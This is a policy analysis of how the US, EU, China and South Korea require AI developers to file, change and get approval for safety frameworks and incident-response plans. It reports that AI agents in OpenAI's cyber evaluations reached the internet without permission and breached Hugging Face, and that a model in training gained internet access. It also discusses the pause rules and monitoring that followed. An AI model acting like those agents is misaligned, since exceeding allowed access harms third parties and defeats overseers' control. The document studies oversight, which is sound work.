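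Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for changing its safety plan. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, and passing them does not prove that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have come out. Some of the strongest security measures may be impossible for one company to achieve, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Above all, Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund add that the old pledge gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

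Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned commitments that others had relied on. Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking a pledge to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas disclosing high risk in a Risk Report and justifying the release anyway will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. Even so, they came to view the update more favourably than at first, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

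The competition argument is a good reason to doubt one company's pledge, but it is also the usual argument for a rule that binds every company. Anthropic, which withdrew the pledge, partly accepts this. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund reasonably reply that Anthropic should then campaign harder for regulation.

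### OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
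| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation; on-call responders advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert reveals a serious compromise inside OpenAI, which takes the affected system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
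| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious internal activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the breach, tells Hugging Face and starts containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new rules and describes its training pauses |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July intrusion, then about a day to begin containing it. It learned almost by accident that its agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

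The most serious failures came earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, responders connected the alert to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. After the July alert, incident-response leaders didn't understand how far the agents had been coordinating, and testing resumed two days later. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) describes the problem in its title, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

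Nearly all of this rests on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, published an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision on 27 June and the response after 19 July.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. By then, OpenAI had found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, so the breach was not the only reason for the new precautions.

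The new rule on pausing addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the evaluation continued after an alert. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders would probably have had to stop the June run if the alert had counted as critical. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of the amount used to run the models it covers.

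OpenAI adopted new safeguards before it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that was supposed to govern them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on the planned revision, which OpenAI said would bring the safeguards together in the framework. If OpenAI had been required to file only the framework, a regulator would have learned little from it during July and August, when staff were already working under different rules.

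In another incident, on 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can halt model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that models now need a safety review before they advance to the next stage of development or deployment.

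### What prior approval would have delayed

A rule requiring approval for every change would have delayed OpenAI's improvements as well as Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge. If OpenAI had submitted the 30-minute rule on the day it announced it, and an agency had taken 60 days to approve it, the rule would have taken effect on 17 October, nearly a month after the September incident. It isn't clear how much the new monitoring helped in September, but keeping the weaker rule in force during the review would have had no safety benefit. The emergency pauses should not have needed approval, because a developer that stops a dangerous run is carrying out its plan, even if the plan doesn't mention that kind of pause.

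Delaying Anthropic's version 3.0 would have done much less harm. The company was preparing for a situation that, by its own account, had "not yet arisen", so it could have waited two months while an agency examined its reasons. A refusal would have been harder to justify, because it would have kept the pledge in Anthropic's policy without imposing one on its competitors. It might also have delayed the new Risk Reports, unless the agency could approve parts of a revision separately. Companies that expected such refusals would also have a reason to promise less in their first plans.

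If the approval rule had covered only Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the company might still have been able to drop the pledge from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy without approval.

The narrower security standard of May 2025 is a better candidate for review before taking effect, because it was a short change to a specific safeguard and an outside expert could have checked the technical reason for it. Anthropic's board already approves changes in consultation with the trust, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect. Sending that text to an agency a few weeks earlier would have added little work, but the agency would have needed a way to act quickly if waiting also delayed the new protections.

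Outside approval might have helped OpenAI most on 7 July, when the company resumed its evaluations after an incident. A rule requiring approval for changes to the safety plan would not have covered that decision to restart. Requiring a regulator's consent before the restart could have prevented the breach if the regulator had asked what the agents had been doing and insisted on an answer. But OpenAI's leaders didn't yet understand the extent of the problem, so a regulator relying on their account could easily have approved the restart.

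## The European Union: frameworks sent to the AI Office

Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice for AI give the AI Office the full, unredacted text of their safety framework within five business days of adopting or changing it. They don't have to wait for a reply, so a new version can be in use before any official has read it. California's law doesn't require developers to give a regulator an unredacted copy.

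### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models, whose failures could harm people across the EU. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and that the European Commission can designate others. Most of the US laws set their threshold at ten times that amount. CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider range of harms than any US state law.

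Article 55 adds extra duties. Providers must evaluate their models and test them for weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The duty to write a framework comes from the code of practice provided for in Article 56, a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they meet the Act's requirements. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules on frameworks and incidents.

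OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the code's signatories, according to Arab48. The European Commission's (2025) list also includes lesser-known firms such as Accexible. Signing has little effect on the safety duties of a company that has no model with systemic risk, because the safety chapter covers only those models.

A developer that doesn't sign the code still has to comply with Article 55. Unless it follows a European harmonised standard, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess (*Article 55*). The code's filing deadlines wouldn't apply to this developer, but the Commission would examine its methods individually, which could be more intrusive. Signatories aren't immune either, since under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

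Signatories send their documents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Marcelin (2026) explains in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that member states share the work of enforcing the Act as a whole. But only the Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*.

### What a developer files

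A signatory must adopt its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then has five business days to send the framework to the AI Office, which should therefore have it no later than about a week before launch.

The framework outlines the developer's safety measures. For each major risk, the developer normally defines tiers based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards needed at each tier. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The framework has to explain how the developer divides responsibility for managing risk and how it approves changes to the framework.

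It is less clear whether the framework must include an incident-response plan, because the code's list of contents doesn't mention one. METR (2025) interprets the duty as covering commitments 2 to 6 of the code, on risk assessment and on safety and security measures, which would make the process for reporting incidents (commitment 9) an optional addition. But the framework has to describe the developer's mitigations, and the code's glossary counts commitments 7 to 10 as "governance mitigations", so a broader reading is probably right. Even METR's reading would include the security team's response to breaches. Either way, a high-level description is enough, so the AI Office may get something like OpenAI's two-page summary of its incident plan, without the playbooks that staff use in an emergency.

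The code is more specific about who is in charge. It makes "managing the response to serious incidents" part of what it calls risk ownership. A company can give that role to executives who also run research or products, on conditions that include support and monitoring by another executive who runs neither. These executives have the authority to act quickly, but they may also be the most reluctant to take a product offline. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these roles and provides a checklist for assigning them.

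The developer also sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. This report is much more detailed than the framework. It has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. It contains all relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer can redact only what national security law requires.

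An incident, a near miss or a change in the model's abilities can trigger a new Model Report. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the earlier justification, it must finish the new report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

The public may see less than it does in California. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

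### How updates work

A developer must reassess its framework within 12 months of placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. A serious incident or near miss can provide such grounds, even if it involves a similar model from another company. The Hugging Face breach could have required Anthropic or Google to reassess its framework if the breach suggested that one of that company's models also posed an unacceptable risk. California lets developers decide which events trigger an early reassessment.

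In the reassessment, the developer examines whether its measures are suitable for its current models and for how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed the framework and records any departures, with the reasons for them. It must make any needed changes to the framework "without undue delay".

Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog of what changed and why. The AI Office also receives the full text, so its staff can find changes that the log leaves out. Unlike California's rule on material changes, the code doesn't exempt minor edits.

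The five business days start when the developer has "confirmed" the new version, meaning it has obtained the approvals its own governance procedures require. The developer therefore has some control over the deadline. If staff start working under a new rule in July and the board approves the revised framework in October, the five days start in October. OpenAI left a similar gap after the Hugging Face breach. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to date, but the code doesn't set a number of days for this.

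### If the AI Office doesn't reply

The code sets a notification rule, under which developers send their frameworks to the AI Office but don't need its approval. There is no waiting period after filing, so an update can take effect as soon as the developer confirms it. If the AI Office never replies, its silence doesn't count as approval, and the Commission can still object later.

A developer may submit its Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. The developer can launch the model in the meantime.

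Under the code, OpenAI's 30-minute rule on pausing could have taken effect immediately. So could Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, if the pledge had been in the framework it filed. Anthropic would have sent five notifications for its five policy versions in 2026, without having to delay any of them.

The code limits how far a developer can weaken its framework. The framework must be at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. A developer may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The developer makes this decision itself, but the AI Office could later argue that a weakened framework was no longer state of the art. That would be harder if several leading developers had weakened their frameworks at the same time, because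 the AI Office would have fewer examples of better practice to cite. California's S.B. 53 gives the state's Attorney General no comparable standard to apply.

### Incident response and reporting deadlines

The code requires a security team that monitors alerts and handles breaches "in a timely and effective manner". Developers must also devote enough resources to track and report each incident, given its severity and their model's involvement. The code doesn't set a time limit for containment, and it doesn't require developers to hold rehearsals or name a person who may shut down a model. Developers can replace the listed security measures with others that achieve the same objectives.

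The reporting rules are much more precise. The deadline depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, directly or indirectly, is enough to require a report.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
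| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the events that led to it, what the developer has done or intends to do, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer can add its root-cause analysis later. The final report must also include any patterns from the developer's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

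Unlike California's S.B. 53, the code makes the theft of model weights reportable even if nobody is hurt. But it has no equivalent of S.B. 53's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers to life.

The five-day deadline could have mattered in the July 2026 breach. If OpenAI knew on 5 July that its models were involved in the compromise of its own systems, and if that compromise counted as a serious incident under the code, a first report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents began compromising Hugging Face's systems. An official who read the report that day might have asked why OpenAI had resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but would have had little time to act. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

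### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its powers range from asking questions to more severe measures.

*Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* allows the Commission to ask a developer for the documents it has drawn up and any other information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

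If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* adds that the office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to conduct the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

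The Commission can then request safety measures, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines. This gives it more power over a model on the market than any official has under S.B. 53.

In the July 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 93*, the general power to request compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, on which the code bases its framework rules. If a developer had a weak containment plan, the Commission would therefore apparently have to evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk before it could request specific mitigations. It could instead restrict or recall the model, but that would be a drastic response to a few flaws in a framework.

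Article 93 also allows something like an approved plan. During a structured dialogue, a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This gives the developer a clear answer, which an ordinary filing doesn't, but only after the Commission has started considering whether to intervene.

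### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a public announcement that weekend by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible.

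The requests came in two sets, one of which covered model safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, on copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) gives a similar total for both subjects together. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, so it isn't clear how many developers had to answer the safety questions.

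It is also unclear whether these first requests were binding. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes information requests in general as legally binding, but says companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about AI systems, although they can be fined for a misleading answer. The same may be true of simple requests about general-purpose models.

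Recent incidents prompted the safety questions. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, so it doesn't have to rely only on developers' accounts.

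The safety questions covered subjects that a good framework and Model Report should already address. The Commission may have asked them because the filings were too general, or because some recipients hadn't signed the code and so hadn't filed a framework. It may also have wanted answers it could fine a developer for if they proved misleading. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the questions and the filings.

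By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab48 noted that a request does not establish a violation. The AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers yet.

### The case for and against filing without an answer

A developer that sends its framework to the AI Office and hears nothing doesn't know whether the office found it adequate, misunderstood it or never read it. The developer might spend a year building safeguards that the Commission later rejects. After an incident, officials may also have to explain why they raised no concerns about a framework they already had.

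The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter anticipated part of this problem. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the AI Office to keep giving guidance on how to comply as the technology changes. They also wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and warned that its existing staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines. The statement dates from July 2025, before the filing duty took effect, so it doesn't prove that the office has ignored filings. But guidance has been slow on at least one subject. The European Commission thought the rule on defining responsibilities for managing risk needed clarification more than any other part of the code's commitment on the subject, yet it published its analysis of who should hold those responsibilities 15 months after the code.

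Supporters of notification can reply that it keeps responsibility with the developer. If the AI Office had approved a framework, the developer could point to that approval when the framework failed. The office would have based its approval on a high-level text, probably without knowing how the developer's staff would behave in an emergency. Under the current rules, the Commission can question a developer after an incident without first withdrawing an approval.

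That is a good reason to avoid formal approval, but it doesn't justify leaving filings unanswered. The AI Office could send each developer questions within a month and state that the questions don't amount to approval. The developer would learn of weaknesses early and remain responsible for fixing them. This would be manageable for the 5 to 15 providers that the drafters expected the safety chapter to cover. It would be much harder if hundreds of models met the 10^25 threshold, which the drafters warned could happen within a few years.

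## China and South Korea: documents filed with a ministry or regulator

In China, a company must get its own chatbot through a government review, which includes tests of the model, before offering it to the public. South Korea lets developers of the largest models release them first and send its science ministry evidence of their safety work later. Neither country clearly requires a developer to submit its incident-response plan, whereas signatories of the EU's code send the AI Office their full safety frameworks.

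### Registering a public AI service in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the filing system with its provincial offices. The main legal basis is Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which CAC issued with six other agencies. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Wang and Yang, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, advise companies to read these phrases broadly, because officials may apply them to almost any service that gives the public information.

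The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a developer can train and test a model internally without filing anything under the measures. They would not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, even if a Chinese company had run them.

Guangzhou's official guide to algorithm and model filing sets out three procedures, and a company may have to complete more than one.

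| Procedure | Who completes it | Main documents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Services that can influence public opinion | Safety self-assessment, signed commitment, account of how the company meets its safety responsibilities, text for publication | Within 10 working days of starting the service |
| Model filing | Public generative AI services | Security assessment, user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, test accounts | Officials review it before issuing a filing number |
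| Registration | Public services that call a model someone else has already filed | Much the same, without the security assessment | Officials review it before issuing a launch number |

Algorithm filing resembles "use and file" in American insurance, since the company can start the service before filing. Model filing is much more demanding. The company gets a form from the provincial office, assesses its own model and submits the results. Provincial officials read the documents and test the model. If they aren't satisfied, the company can revise the documents or adjust the model and try again. Once the province is satisfied, the national CAC repeats the review and the technical assessment. A company that fails at the national stage has to start the filing again.

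The company has to provide test accounts, some with its additional content controls on and some with them off, so officials can see how the model behaves by itself and how much the controls help. California's officials do not get comparable access.

But the review is mostly about what a chatbot might produce. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, groups its requirements under training data, model security and safety measures, and its annex of main risks covers training data and generated content. It followed a technical document, TC260-003, from February 2024. Jia Kai explained in a Tsinghua University policy brief that the earlier document wasn't binding but gave officials an important reference for judging a service's safety. Guangzhou's list of documents doesn't include an incident-response plan, though a company might describe one in its security assessment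 or its account of safety responsibilities.

### Filing in name, approval in practice

The Chinese term for these procedures, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. Chinese scholars disagree about how much power filing gives the regulator. Liu Tianlong (2025) finds that the legal nature of algorithm filing is disputed and argues for treating it as an administrative fact, which is closer to keeping a record than to granting permission. A 2025 article in a social science journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China similarly proposes that the law confirm that the authorities' role is to receive the documents and conduct a procedural review.

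Model filing is already prior approval in practice, because officials can withhold a filing number until the company changes the model.

Article 17 doesn't explicitly require companies to wait for the number before launching. But the Guangzhou guide calls the procedure "launch filing", and app stores give companies another reason to wait. In July 2023, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023), a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. The store relied on older rules, since the generative AI measures took effect two weeks later. A company could probably find a way to launch without a number, but it would risk losing access to users.

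The guide gives no time limit for the provincial or national review, and it doesn't say that a filing is approved if the reviewers don't respond. Model filing therefore looks like strict prior approval rather than deemed approval.

Official counts show that the system can at least handle a large number of filings. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 446 services completed national filing in 2025, more than one a day. The total since April 2024 had reached 748, plus 435 registered applications that relied on filed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports that CAC added 48 services and 46 applications in January and February, and Digital Policy Alert's next update reports another 72 services and 49 applications in March and April. That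 brought the totals to 868 services and 530 applications by the end of April 2026.

These figures count only successes and leave out refusals, withdrawals and models that companies had to change, so they can't show how often the review catches a real problem. They also don't show how many services skip the process. The law firm Merits & Tree's AI bulletin for July 2026 reports that CAC had acted against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of an enforcement campaign, but that total isn't limited to services without a filing.

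### Changes to a Chinese model

Article 17 also requires providers to follow the procedures for changing or cancelling a filing. The Guangzhou guide doesn't explain which changes to a model would require it to be tested again. No official text appears to define how much a developer can alter a filed model, or its safeguards, before a new review is needed.

This is a large gap for a technology that companies update often. If every retrained version needed a new number, the two-stage review would delay safety fixes as well as other updates. If only a new product needed one, a company could pass the review with strong safeguards and weaken them afterwards. A cautious company would probably ask its provincial office before making a big change, but the answer could differ between provinces.

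### Companion chatbots and their emergency plans

China has a more explicit rule for services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. Five agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), which took effect on 15 July. They don't cover customer service, work assistants or research tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction.

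Article 9 requires providers to have systems for risk planning and emergency response, and enough staff and technical measures for the service's type and size. Much of this concerns emergencies affecting users. If a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm, for example, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact.

The provider submits a security assessment to the provincial office, and Article 23 requires that assessment to examine how the provider recognises users in crisis, responds and intervenes. The provider doesn't send the emergency plan itself, so officials get the company's evaluation of its emergency response but not the instructions its staff would follow.

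A provider has to carry out and submit an assessment when:

- it launches the service or adds related functions;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users;
- a safety risk might affect national security or the public interest.

CAC can add other triggers, and provincial or national officials can order an assessment at any time. But a provider that loosened its rules for contacting guardians, without adding a function or adopting new technology, might not have to submit anything. The provider would be the first to decide whether the change created a risk to the public interest, a question that would be open to argument.

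The measures don't require the provider to wait for an answer to its assessment. Provincial offices must review the reports and check the facts every year, and can inspect a company on site if necessary. They can order a new assessment if the provider didn't do the first one properly. But app stores must check that an app has its assessment and filing, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. In practice, then, a provider needs the paperwork before launch, even though an official may not read the assessment until months later.

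Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records. It sets no deadline for telling the regulator. China's general cybersecurity rules separately require incident reporting. Fines under the companion rules are small, at most 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) where a violation has harmed someone's life or health, but officials can also order a company to stop the service, which would usually cost it far more.

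### South Korea's duty to submit results

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Article 32 contains the duties closest to those in American and European safety laws. An operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's life cycle, and set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains that the operator must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

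The decree that implements the act sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations, the same as in most US laws. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that the AI must also represent the state of the art and have the potential for widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that very few models would qualify. The law also covers foreign systems that affect Korean users or markets, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), so it can apply to American developers with no office in the country.

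A developer has to show the ministry the results of its risk management, which isn't the same as filing the plan its staff would use in an emergency. BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) describes draft guidelines on how to document the results and what evidence to provide. A developer might attach its incident-response plan as evidence, but Article 32, as Chambers and Cooley describe it, doesn't name the plan as a required document. Neither Chambers nor Cooley mentions a step at which the ministry approves the results before a model is released.

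The ministry can still open a fact-finding investigation if it suspects that a developer has failed to manage risks, set up an incident system or submit results, according to Shin & Kim. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* adds that the minister can then issue suspension or corrective orders, and that a company that disobeys can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. BKL's examples of finable conduct include disobeying a corrective order, but they do not include submitting poor results. The ministry would apparently have to order a developer to fix a weak incident system before it could fine the developer.

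Even those fines are on hold at first, because the government planned a grace period. It had not decided how long the period would last in September 2025, and Asia News Network reported in January 2026 that it might be extended. The fine would hardly matter to a company with billions of dollars in revenue, though an order to suspend a service would.

### South Korea's unfinished rules on changes and incidents

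The act leaves the details to a ministry notice, and the September 2025 draft answered the question about changes fairly well. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, developers would have submitted results:

- three months after confirmation, which seems to mean confirmation that the rules cover the system;
- one month after a material change or the discovery of a new risk;
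- every year after that.

Under that draft, a developer could have changed its safeguards immediately and told the ministry within a month. That resembles California's 30-day deadline for explaining a change, except that the developer would have reported to officials. Baker Botts doesn't define "material change", and it isn't clear whether the term covered weakening an incident-response plan without changing the model.

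The notice was still a draft in August 2026, seven months after the act took effect. BSA (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked the ministry to postpone it until a study group had finished reviewing the act. BSA complained that the new draft didn't define "substantial modification", which determines when a company that alters someone else's model takes on all the duties of Article 32. ZwillGen gives some examples, including changes to a model's architecture and fine-tuning that alters its risks. These examples help to decide who is responsible for a modified model, but not when a developer must report a change to its own safety plan. No final official text appears to specify that either.

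The August draft was stricter about incidents. The 2025 version set a seven-day deadline for serious incidents, according to Baker Botts. The August draft would require a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident. After that report, the developer would have seven days to describe its initial response and 15 days to explain the cause, the damage, the removal of remaining risks and its plan to prevent a recurrence.

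BSA called the deadlines too short and the definition of an incident too vague. It has a point about the definition, which counts any "risk" that becomes real, including an infringement of fundamental rights. South Korea's constitution protects a long list of those rights, so a chatbot's false statement about someone might qualify. BSA warned that companies could respond by assessing fewer risks. It also proposed that the deadlines run only from when a company confirms an incident. This is less convincing, because a company that investigated slowly would get more time to report.

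In July 2026, a 24-hour deadline might have helped more than the EU's five-day one, because OpenAI's first report would have been due on 6 July, the day before the company resumed its evaluations. But the draft might not have covered the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, since it isn't clear that this had yet harmed anyone's safety or rights.

### A check before launch or evidence afterwards

China's review gives officials the most influence before launch, when a company wants permission and may accept changes it would otherwise resist. South Korea's approach avoids delaying the launch and covers development as well as public use. However, the developer may already have released the model and built products on it by the time the ministry reads the results.

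OpenAI's 30-minute rule on pausing concerns internal research, so China's filing system would not have delayed it or brought it to an official's attention. Under South Korea's 2025 draft, OpenAI could have adopted the rule immediately, though it might have had to report it within a month. It could also have relaxed the limit to three hours later without waiting. The ministry would then have had to notice the change in a set of results and order the company to reverse it.

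China's test accounts may be the better idea to copy, because they let officials check a company's claims about its safeguards for themselves. An incident-response plan needs a different test. For example, an official could watch staff rehearse their response to the theft of a model's weights, and time how long they take to find someone with the authority to shut the system down.

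## Bills and proposals for a United States federal rule

Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to write an incident-response plan, and the main bills before it would let developers adopt and change their plans without approval. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would make large developers publish safety frameworks and make the largest hire licensed private bodies to judge those frameworks. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day. It would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, but not to file a plan.

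The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants more than either bill offers. Under its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, developers would file frameworks with a federal regulator, which would judge them itself. The White House has so far relied on a voluntary accord. Six chief executives, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

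| Proposal | Who receives the plan | Who judges whether it is good enough | Effect of a change | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The public; officials get the full text if the developer redacts it | A licensed private body, for the very largest developers | Immediate, with a public justification within 30 days | Commerce can suspend a model for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days |
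| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Nobody | Immediate, but the company must keep its ability to shut down | Homeland Security can order a shutdown after an incident |
| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator, which publishes it | The government | The plan must still meet the federal minimum | Senior officials can halt work for 72 hours, or longer if they go to court |
| White House accord | No duty to file | Internal and external auditors | No legal restriction | None |

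### What developers would write and who would see it

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) places heavier duties on bigger companies. A "large" developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. State laws set their revenue threshold at $500 million a year, so the bill's "large" category would also cover a heavily funded start-up with few customers.

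Every large developer would have to publish and follow a framework on nine subjects, including identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. That wording is close to California's, but a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements on all nine subjects. Those requirements could include a named person with the power to take a model offline, a time limit for containment or a yearly rehearsal, none of which California requires.

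The bill's minimum requirements may not bind anyone. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but Section 4 of the bill, which creates the duty to write a framework and sets the penalty for breaking it, doesn't mention those requirements. A court would probably read the two sections together, but adding one phrase would remove the doubt.

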